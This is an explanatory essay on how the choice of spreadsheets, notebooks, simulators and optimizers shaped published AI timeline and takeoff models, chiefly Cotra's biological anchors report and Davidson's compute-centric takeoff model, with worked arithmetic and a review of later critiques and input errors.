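# How modeling tool choice shaped published AI timeline and takeoff models

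## What the models calculate and the tools they are written in

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, such as the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Takeoff is the transition from AI with large effects on the world to AI that can do all or nearly all of that work, and takeoff speed is how long the transition takes. Forecasters often reason about both informally, but since 2020 several researchers have published quantitative models, in which a reader can in principle trace a forecast back to its inputs.

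These models use quite different software. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) came with a spreadsheet and a Python notebook. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) simulates an economy in Python and has a public website, takeoffspeeds.com. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a numerical optimizer. The timelines model for the scenario AI 2027 is a script that draws random numbers. The AI Futures Model came later, and METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, replied to it with a model that has only eight parameters.

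Each modeling tool makes some calculations easy and others tedious, so an author's choice of tool may have shaped what the model contains. The author may instead have settled the theory first and then picked a tool that could run it. Telling which happened requires knowing the arithmetic that the compute-based models share.

### Two kinds of forecast

These models measure the effort of training an AI system in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on a computer. A timeline model starts with a training requirement, the number of FLOP assumed sufficient to train the AI in question with the algorithms of a base year (usually 2020). It compares this requirement with the amount of training that developers can afford in each later year. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the requirement. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divides the question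 this way in its guide to Cotra's report, and splits affordability further into better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. It considers affordability easier to estimate because there are trends to extrapolate. The requirement can't be looked up because nobody has yet trained the AI in question.

A takeoff model needs a second threshold. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how many years will pass between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from changing their workflows as needed and could finish within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that there are also enough computers to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people.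 Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. One lucky success, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact, since regulation could delay the use of a very capable AI for decades. It measures impact takeoff by the time annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. It also discusses a test from the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Two models can therefore report different takeoff speeds just because they measure the time between different events.

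Davidson calls the distance between his two thresholds the effective FLOP gap and measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If the requirement for AGI (AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks) is held fixed, a wider gap means that takeoff is slower but AGI comes sooner, which many readers find backwards. This is because a wider gap puts the 20% threshold lower, so useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

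### The three-factor equation

To find out how fast developers cross a gap, Davidson multiplies three things:

effective training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the budget of the largest training run in dollars, multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. It measures physical compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it. FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP a developer in 2020 would have needed to match one FLOP today. If the same system now takes half as many FLOP as it did in 2020, the efficiency is 2. A modeller could instead treat better algorithms as reducing the compute required for training, and would get the same date as long as the model did not count the improvement twice.

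In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s figures for 2022, an A100 chip rents for about $1 an hour and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $10 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁴, close to the size of the largest publicly known training run of the time. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency since 2020, the $10 million run would have an effective compute of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

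Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson works an example in which AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and some weaker AI requires 10³⁰, a gap of 6 OOMs. He lets spending grow at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, which add to 110%. Growth at rate g for t years multiplies a quantity by e^(gt), so the crossing time solves

e^(1.1 × t) = 10⁶, which gives t = 13.8 / 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years.

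The rates here are instantaneous, like continuously compounded interest, which a reader can easily miss. At an instantaneous rate of 110%, effective compute triples every year. If 30%, 40% and 40% were ordinary year-on-year increases, the yearly factor would be 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.5, and the crossing would take almost 15 years, more than two years longer. Reports can describe both kinds of rate in the same words, so a reader needs the formula to tell which is meant.

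The rates need not stay constant. Davidson's estimate that assumes no help from AI uses a gap of 4 OOMs. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. Growth drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year once that share can rise no further. Davidson uses an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives a takeoff of about 8 years.

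All of these calculations use exogenous growth rates, meaning that the modeller sets them outside the model. An endogenous quantity is one the model calculates from its other quantities. Once AI begins to speed up AI research, the growth of algorithmic efficiency should be endogenous. The model then has a feedback loop, because its output at one date changes its inputs at the next. For example, Davidson's 6 OOMs can be split into three stages of 2 OOMs, with help from AI doubling the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at each new stage. The stages and the doubling are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

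| Stage | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 OOMs | 30% | 40% | 40% | 110% | 4.2 |
| 2 to 4 OOMs | 30% | 40% | 80% | 150% | 3.1 |
| 4 to 6 OOMs | 30% | 40% | 160% | 230% | 2.0 |

With feedback, the total falls from 12.6 years to about 9.3. Most of the reduction comes in the last stage, which takes 2.0 years instead of 4.2, while the first stage still takes 4.2. Feedback of this size shortens the total by about a quarter but the last stage by about half, so leaving it out distorts a forecast of the final date less than an estimate of takeoff speed.

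A feedback loop can sometimes be solved by hand. In a footnote to the edition of his summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson lets x be the share of the gap still to cross, which falls from 1 to 0. Without AI help, the speed is always 1, and the last fraction f of the gap takes f units of time. With AI help, the speed is 1/x, which rises as the gap closes, and the last fraction takes f²/2. The speed-up is therefore 2/f. Davidson sets f to 0.8, for the passage from 20% to 100% of tasks, and gets 2.5. His full simulation also found that automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. One matching number is weak evidence that the formula captures how the simulation works, but it does suggest that the size of the effect depends more on the assumption of accelerating progress than on the details of the simulated economy.

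In the larger model, AI speeds up software research, chip research and economic growth at once, and each of these raises the compute available for better AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simulation because Davidson knew of no simple way to derive an overall takeoff speed analytically from feedback loops like these.

### What each tool makes easy

A spreadsheet displays every intermediate number. A reader can click on any cell, see its formula and overwrite it, and the results update at once. This suits the three-factor equation well, with one column for each factor and one for the product. But formulas refer to cell addresses, so following one causal link may mean jumping across several sheets. An error in one cell among thousands of similar ones is also hard to spot.

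A spreadsheet can represent feedback, despite the common claim that it can't, because each row can be a time step, the interval by which a model advances before it recalculates its quantities. In the invented example above, one column would hold the OOMs crossed so far, a second would look up the matching growth rate, and the next row would add that year's progress to the total. Yearly rows give about 9.7 years instead of the 9.3 that monthly rows give, because each yearly row applies its opening growth rate to the whole year. A simulator written in any other language would have the same error with long time steps.

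Davidson used sheets in this way. If growth in annual spending on chip research rises from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending lags behind, and according to Davidson it passes 10% only after about 8 years. He links a sheet that illustrates this lag, which takes only a running total to calculate. His toy model of takeoff is also in Google Sheets, and he directs readers who find the effects of automation confusing to a version that includes those effects.

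A notebook is a document that mixes text with code the reader can run, and Google's Colab service hosts notebooks so that readers don't have to install anything. Notebooks are convenient for forecasting because their code can work on a whole array of numbers at once. One line of Python can draw 10,000 training requirements at random from a stated distribution, and another can compare all of them with the compute developers can afford in a given year. The share of draws that developers can afford is the probability that the AI has arrived by then. Running a model many times on random inputs is called Monte Carlo simulation.

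Monte Carlo can change a model's central estimate as well as put error bars on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total growth rate in Davidson's 6-OOM example is equally likely to be 60% or 160%. The average rate is still 110%, but the crossing takes 23.0 years in one case and 8.6 in the other. Those average to 15.8 years, not the 12.6 years that 110% growth gives. A model that runs only on best guesses can miss this. Monte Carlo results are harder to inspect, though. A reader can check a cell by eye but not an array of 10,000 draws, so most people look at a histogram and trust the rest.

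Spreadsheets can generate random numbers too, and notebooks can step through time, but doing both at once is awkward in a spreadsheet. A model with 20 quantities and monthly steps over 80 years fills 19,200 cells. Repeating it for 10,000 random draws would fill 192 million. A program can run the same loop 10,000 times and store only the results it needs. The computing is still a burden, and when Epoch AI announced the website for Davidson's model in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, it asked people with experience in optimising large Monte Carlo analyses to get in touch.

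Equations that need solving at every step cause a different difficulty. In a model of an economy, for example, the number of people working on a task may depend on the wage, while the wage depends on how many people work on it, so neither can be calculated first. The computer has to guess a value, check whether the two sides agree, improve the guess until they do, and repeat this each period. Spreadsheet programs offer goal-seeking and iterative calculation for such problems, but these features work best on one problem at a time. In Python, a programmer can call a solver function inside a loop.

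A simulator in a code repository suits models with feedback loops. The program keeps a state, such as the current stocks of chips, capital and software, and carries it from one time step to the next. In Davidson's model, each step first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, then uses that to determine which tasks AI can automate, and then updates software, hardware and spending. Adding another loop takes a few more lines of code. This is convenient for the author but may tempt them to add too many, since every added mechanism brings more parameters to estimate and more interactions for the reader to follow.

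A simulator of this sort still needs a rule for what people do. Davidson assumes that investment in AI grows faster once AI can automate a certain share of tasks, and he calls his treatment of investment "hacky assumptions" because it does not model anyone's incentives. In an optimizer, the modeller instead specifies a goal, such as consumer welfare over many decades, and the constraints of the economy, and the program searches for the investment path that scores highest. Spending in 2030 then depends on what it will earn in 2040. A model that only steps forward needs an added device for expectations to represent this. But an optimizer's results are harder for readers to trace, because the reason a number rises in a particular year involves every other year and the chosen goal, while in a simulator readers can look at the year before.

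Some models also have a playground, a web page where readers can change the inputs and see new results without touching the code. Epoch AI built one for Davidson's model, with graphs of the main variables and tables of results. *GATE* also has an interactive platform, where users can vary assumptions about AI development, preferences and economic frictions. Playgrounds open models to a wider audience, because a policy analyst who would never install a Python package may well adjust inputs on a web page. They run on top of another tool and can't calculate anything that the underlying code couldn't.

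Few projects use only one tool. According to the instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code repository behind that playground, the user copies a Google Sheet, sets the parameters there and passes the sheet's address to the Python program. The inputs are in a spreadsheet, the equations in a repository and the published results on a website, so the label "a Python model" describes only the equations.

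### What an outsider can check

For every one of these models, it is worth asking what the tool encouraged or excluded and what an outsider could check. If a spreadsheet model has no feedback, that is weak evidence that the tool excluded it, because a spreadsheet can represent a feedback loop with a column of time steps. The author may have judged the effect small or lacked data for it. Better evidence would be an author's report of dropping a mechanism because the software could not run it, or a case where an author changed tools and kept the theory.

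The second question is about audits, in which an outsider checks that a model works as described and that its results follow from its stated inputs. A model can pass an audit and still forecast badly. Four different activities are called checking, and a model may make one of them easy and another impossible.

*Rerunning* means executing the model unchanged to check whether it produces the published numbers. The repository for Davidson's model lists a command for each analysis, from a single run with best-guess inputs to the Monte Carlo. A rerun catches an outdated chart or a figure copied wrongly into a report, but not a mistaken equation, because the unchanged model repeats the mistake.

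*Changing inputs* shows which assumptions affect the result most. A reader can change a few values by hand in a playground, and a script can do it systematically. One of the repository's commands moves each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay at the best guess, then ranks the parameters by their effect on takeoff length. Because it changes one parameter at a time, it can miss two assumptions that matter only in combination.

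Readers have to check a model's formulas to discover that they differ from its description, and Davidson's model shows why a reader might want to. The repository's instructions describe the aggressive and conservative values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution from which the Monte Carlo draws, so a tenth of the draws for each input should lie outside the two values. Yet in a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson writes that his sampling procedure never goes outside them. The two texts may belong to different versions of the program, but a reader who cares about the extreme outcomes cannot tell from the prose which rule produced the published tables. Reading the code would settle the question, but the same instructions open by advising people not to look at it yet because it needs cleaning up.

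*Changing the structure* means altering a structural assumption, which is a choice of equations or causal links rather than an input's value. Davidson's model treats software and compute as inputs to AI development and leaves out data, as he says in his list of limitations. No existing parameter can faithfully represent the belief that a shortage of good training data will slow progress. Lowering the returns to software research would slow progress in the model, but for the wrong reason and probably at the wrong time. A critic has to write a new equation and connect it to the old ones. A playground does not allow this. In a copied spreadsheet it could take one more column, and in a repository it requires understanding the code and then editing it.

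## Biological anchors: a spreadsheet and a Python notebook

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the year in which a developer could first afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy, where she was a researcher, wanted to know whether TAI might be only 10 or 20 years away. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Cotra described this effect as the economy growing ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictures a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

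The forecast estimates when TAI will become affordable to train, which Cotra uses as a proxy for when it will arrive. She told Filan that TAI could come earlier than her model implies if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before any single model could. It could come later if developers had enough computers but lacked the data or training environments.

### Six guesses at the requirement

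To estimate the training requirement, Cotra starts from the human brain, the one existing example of general intelligence. Her central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times that, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. This is because human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than nature's, but the model would not have to match a person at everything, which might save a factor of ten.

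Running a model is much cheaper than training it. For training, Cotra uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of samples of experience that training needs, a rule she bases on how data requirements grow with the size of existing models. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

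The horizon length, H, is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Training a language model provides feedback on each predicted word almost at once. But Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution probably selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. If training has to do something similar, each sample could be a subjective year long. She also lists several ways to shorten the horizon. For example, human overseers could reward behaviour they expect to work out well later, or researchers could teach a model short steps of reasoning that it then combines into long decisions.

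She deals with the uncertainty by splitting the horizon into three ranges: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million, and a million to a billion (about 32 years). Each range has its own "neural network anchor", and every factor of ten within a range is equally likely.

For the medium-horizon anchor, the middle of Cotra's range for H is about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours. Her central value for P is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. With the values she uses elsewhere in the report for K (1,700) and α (0.8), the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. Multiplying by H and F gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, about seven times Cotra's published median of 3 × 10³⁴. Her notebook draws the inputs from wide distributions, so the median of the results need not equal the product of the central values. The difference is also small compared with the anchor's spread. But readers can't tell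 where it comes from using only the prose and a calculator, and would have to read the code.

The other three anchors use different biological quantities. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Its median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds a baby takes to become a productive adult, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then multiplies this by about 1,000, because AI systems already need far more data than a child does. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²¹ creatures alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP per second for each creature, roughly the rate of a nematode worm's brain, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

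Some of these distributions imply that companies could already have trained TAI by 2020. Cotra considers this unlikely because someone would have done it, or at least earned a lot by trying. She rules out training requirements below about 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and applies a weaker discount between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. These adjustments remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raise its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

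She guessed some of her weights directly and got the others by subtraction. She puts 90% on the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute being sufficient, and 80% on the long-horizon anchor or a smaller one. She assigns 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short horizon, 30% to the medium horizon and 10% to the genome. That leaves 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low, in which case her calculation assumes no TAI this century.

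### From FLOP to a year

The rest of the calculation is the three-factor equation, which takes the growth rates as inputs. According to Epoch AI's guide, Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

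This example again uses 2050 and the medium-horizon anchor. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and if it grows at 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $510 billion in 2050. The spending limit applies by then, because even a $100 million budget in 2025 would pass $510 billion by 2050 if it doubled every two years. Cotra uses 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020, which she calls optimistic. The price of computation halves twelve times over the thirty years, so a dollar in 2050 buys 4,096 times as much, or 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest run can therefore use about 2.1 × 10³² FLOP.

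If algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the anchor's median falls by the same factor of 4,096, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.3 × 10³⁰. The affordable run is almost 30 times larger than that. The true requirement could still be well above the median, so TAI isn't certain under the anchor.

The table shows how much of each anchor's distribution developers could afford by 2050. The medians and weights are Cotra's. The probabilities come from a simplified calculation that gives every anchor a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and ignores the limits on algorithmic progress. Cotra's own curves have different shapes.

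| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Chance affordable by 2050 (simplified) | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | over 99% | 5.0 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 95% | 19.0 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 79% | 7.9 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 69% | 20.6 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
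| All too low | none | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 57%. Cotra's full model gives about 47% before 2050, so the simplification overestimates the probability but is close enough to show which assumptions matter. The full model gives about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100, and it reaches 50% in 2052. Epoch AI notes that she quotes 2050 as her median because a round number avoids implying too much precision.

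### What each file did

The Colab notebook "Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements" holds the first half of the model, including the anchors, the cut at the low end and the weighted mixture. The template spreadsheet "When required computation may be affordable" holds the second half. Cotra filled in three copies, one each for her best guess, a conservative forecast and an aggressive forecast. She also shared a notebook on computer prices and a spreadsheet that extrapolates the data and computation needed to train models.

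Each tool suits its part of the calculation. Mixing distributions is easy in Python because a program can take 30% of its random draws from the medium-horizon anchor, 20% from the short-horizon anchor and so on, then combine them into one list. The spreadsheet only projects a few trends over 75 years, with a separate limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor.

Sometimes a spreadsheet helped by showing how much a single assumption mattered, which is hard to appreciate from prose alone. One of Cotra's supplementary sheets imagines that a fraction q of training, chosen by the user, goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and about 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Because the training compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, changing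 q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises it by more than five orders of magnitude.

Cotra's plotting software changed how one of the report's charts looks. It automatically rescaled every histogram to a total area of 1, but the six anchors should add up to only 90%, so she added a dummy distribution for the case where every anchor is too low. She explains that the dummy distribution's position on the chart is arbitrary and that it doesn't affect the dates.

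Cotra (2020) also wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, that the research organisation Ought had connected its forecasting platform, Elicit, to the Python model so that users could see other people's forecasts for various parameters. Users could therefore see where others disagreed about the inputs, but not whether they disagreed about the equations.

The three copies of the spreadsheet produce very different forecasts. A table in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability of TAI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. For 2100, the probabilities are 60%, 80% and 90%. The range is a fair indication of how unsure Cotra was, but each copy changes several assumptions at once, so comparing the forecasts does not show which assumption matters most.

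### What the model left out

The model doesn't let AI speed up the research that produces better AI. The algorithms in Cotra's spreadsheets improve at the same rate whether or not AI assistants exist. She did expect AI to help with research, though. In Part 3 of the report, she argues that models trained on short-horizon tasks could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. Her examples include writing routine code, finding errors in it and looking up papers. She adds that the code-completion tools of July 2020 already seemed a little useful.

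Investment in the model doesn't respond to results either. If the evolution anchor is correct and AI is still very far from transformative in 2040, developers keep doubling their budgets until they are spending 1% of GDP on one training run. They follow the same schedule if an anchor that requires much less compute is correct and AI is already earning huge profits by 2030.

A less obvious omission is that Cotra's weights on short and long horizons stay fixed over time. She thinks researchers are more likely to manage to turn long-horizon problems into short ones in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and says a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time.

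Part 3 gives no reason for leaving out AI's help with research, and Cotra keeps her general answers to objections for Part 4. She gives a broader defence in her interview with Filan, where she says the requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude and that she thinks the uncertainty from everything outside the model is considerable but smaller. If that is right, it makes sense to spend most of the effort on the requirement. The weakness of this argument is that errors in a growth rate compound, so an error that looks small for one year can grow to many orders of magnitude over a few decades.

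A spreadsheet can handle feedback, so the tool doesn't explain why Cotra left out AI's help with research. Davidson later added feedback of this kind, which brought the median forward by ten years. The choice of tools better explains why Cotra gave distributions to the quantities in the notebook but single values to the price and algorithm trends in the spreadsheets. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), thinks the model is overconfident because it doesn't treat halving times as distributions that change over time. Random halving times would have been awkward to model in a spreadsheet but easy in the notebook. Cotra may also simply have thought the trends were less uncertain than the biology, so the evidence that the tool had an effect is suggestive at best.

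### What outsiders checked

More than a hundred later posts link to the announcement, including Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from February 2022, and many other reviews and attempts at improvement. Most of the criticisms below concern inputs, some concern structure, and none concern mistakes in the code.

Changing inputs was the easiest way to check Cotra's model, and one reader argues in a review beneath the announcement that it could also substitute for changing the model's structure. The reader says that people who believe data is the real bottleneck can still use the model by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with the trend they expect in data collection. The reader compares the framework to a climate model and thinks every timeline forecast should be a variation on it. The model takes its trends as inputs, so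 the arithmetic is the same whether a trend represents algorithms or data. But the hard part is working out the effect of the data shortage, and the user has to do that separately before entering the result.

Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a more systematic check. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants, including superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), predicted quantities that can be used to infer several of Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. The tournament had no questions about her other inputs, so it could not test the anchors.

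The evolution anchor attracted a lot of criticism. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the objections and their likely effects. Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere both pointed out that rerunning evolution would require simulating an environment as well as brains. Sempere's estimates of the extra computation range from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and even the larger figure is negligible compared with the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Simulating the whole Earth would take far more. One estimate, based on the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, is 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and another, based on simulating molecules, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil also raised the possibility that intelligence may have evolved on Earth partly by luck. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history might understate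 the computation typically needed, by up to six orders of magnitude in his estimate.

The figure of 10⁴⁵ assumes that living things compute with the highest energy efficiency that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt then replaced this with the efficiency of a human brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and with that of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both results are slightly below Cotra's figure, even though Ahuja and Schmidt still regard them as upper limits.

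None of the upward corrections would change the medium-term forecast much. In the simplified calculation, the evolution anchor contributes half a percentage point to the 2050 probability, so raising it to 10⁶⁰ would remove that half point. Hobbhahn's proposal to cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, on the grounds that evolution is an inefficient way to search, has more effect. Moving those seven points to the other anchors, in proportion to their weights, raises the 2050 probability from 57% to about 61%.

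David Roodman criticized the model's structure early, in an April 2020 review of a draft. The review became public only in 2022, with the post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. His main criticism was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra's mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, each of which keeps its share of the probability. But if the anchors are separate measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning combines two bell curves into one that lies between them, closer to the more precise one, and is narrower than either.

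Suppose one anchor gives an estimate of 10³¹ FLOP and another 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. An equal mixture leaves half of the probability around each value. Treating them as independent measurements of the same number gives a single curve around 10³⁴·⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders of magnitude. Cotra's mixture seems more reasonable for horizon lengths, since a horizon of 30 seconds and one of a year can't both be right. It is less obviously right for the lifetime and evolution anchors, because one could argue that both are evidence about the same unknown number. Both methods take about a line of Python, so using a notebook did not make either one easier.

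Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole method. As Alexander describes it, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Changing the model's inputs can't represent such an approach well, because it would suddenly lower the compute requirement at an unknown date.

Cotra's report contains some errors that an outsider can find with a calculator. She estimates the compute needed to train a model to learn new video games quickly, and her printed formula, which uses 10¹¹ parameters, comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her stated answer is 2 × 10²⁵, which is correct for the 3 × 10⁹ parameters she gives a few lines earlier. She also writes that the long-horizon range begins at 8.8 hours, but its stated median of one year is possible only if it begins at a million seconds, the figure in Epoch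 AI's guide. Epoch AI mistakenly swapped the weights of the short and long horizons, which would lower the simplified 2050 figure by between three and four points. These errors are all in the prose and would affect the forecast only if the files contained them too.

The model may become harder to run over time. Google updates Colab's Python version and packages, so a notebook from 2020 may need repairs before it works, whereas ordinary spreadsheet formulas rarely stop working. The Elicit connection depended on a service that Cotra didn't control. A commenter on the post about Roodman's review could not open a linked model in Guesstimate, a web tool for calculations with uncertain numbers.

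### Did the inputs follow the intuition?

With this many uncertain inputs, an author could, even unintentionally, choose values that lead to an answer she already found plausible. Cotra is open about how much judgement went into her numbers. She describes the three orders of magnitude added to the lifetime anchor as somewhat arbitrary. She also does not lower the evolution anchor, although she believes researchers could improve on evolution, and calls this an "easy fudge" to make up for costs she may have missed.

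The objection matters because Cotra accepts a wide range of weights. She can see how someone might put only a one-third probability, instead of 80%, on the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute being enough. Scaling down the other five anchors proportionally and assigning the rest of the 90% to the evolution anchor lowers the simplified probability for 2050 from 57% to 26%. Two people could therefore agree on every equation and trend, stay within the limits Cotra considers defensible, and still differ by a factor of two.

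Some evidence also suggests that the report confirmed what its sponsor already thought. Open Philanthropy had suspected since 2016 that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra told Filan that before she did the report, her colleagues were already acting on the assumption that TAI might be 10 to 20 years away. Her best guess was an 18% chance of TAI by 2036.

The main reply is that the work changed people's minds. Cotra says she was initially most sympathetic to the view that long-horizon training would dominate the cost. After working through the question, she became very uncertain and gave the long horizon half the weight of the medium one. Holden Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, calls the method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral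 source, and a person's account of what changed their mind is not strong evidence. But if Cotra had only been reverse-engineering her first intuition, she would probably have given the long horizon much more weight.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses that critics mention but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits. Setting limits makes tuning less of a problem, since a range is harder to tune than a single date, but it also makes the forecast less informative. The conservative version has a median of 2090, so the limits include both a world in which today's researchers see TAI and one in which most of them do not.

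### Which inputs turned out wrong

Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025, using a report card that John Crox made for Davidson's later model. Cotra was fairly close on willingness to spend and the price of computation, despite the unusual growth in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which has also increased. Her big error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, while the figure was about 200% in Epoch AI's data.

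Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed about 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that doesn't exist yet.

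The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Even without the adjustment, the original 68% would have been far too low.

With all factors combined, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 3.6 times a year, but it grew by 10.7 times. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Starting from the 10²³ FLOP that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute reaches the median of the medium-horizon anchor in about 2041 at the expected rate and about 2031 at the actual rate. Over 20 years the two rates differ by more than nine orders of magnitude, almost the distance between the short-horizon and evolution anchors. The wide range of estimates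 for the compute required was therefore a poor reason to worry less about the trends.

The choice of anchors affected the result less than the amount of argument about them suggests. Alexander says that removing all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The simplified calculation also changes little when the whole 90% goes on the medium horizon, giving 62% by 2050 instead of 57%. However, if algorithms stop improving in 2020, the figure drops to 29%. Stopping the fall in computer prices has the same effect, because the calculation uses the same halving time for both.

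Cotra was open about the weak input, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She expected many readers to change her assumptions. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this passage in a critique that was mostly about Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly predicted faster progress in algorithms. So anyone could find the number, and a few people questioned it. The published model lacked a ranking of inputs by their effect on the date. Such a ranking would have shown how much the date depended on a number taken mostly from one paper. Alexander suggests that if the trends had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified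 them.

Calling the 2052 median wrong is still a judgement about the future, because the event has not happened yet. Alexander compares the median with current forecasts, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also treats it as a forecast of AGI, whereas Cotra defined TAI by a tenfold increase in economic growth, which could come later. But the error in algorithmic progress concerns years that have already passed.

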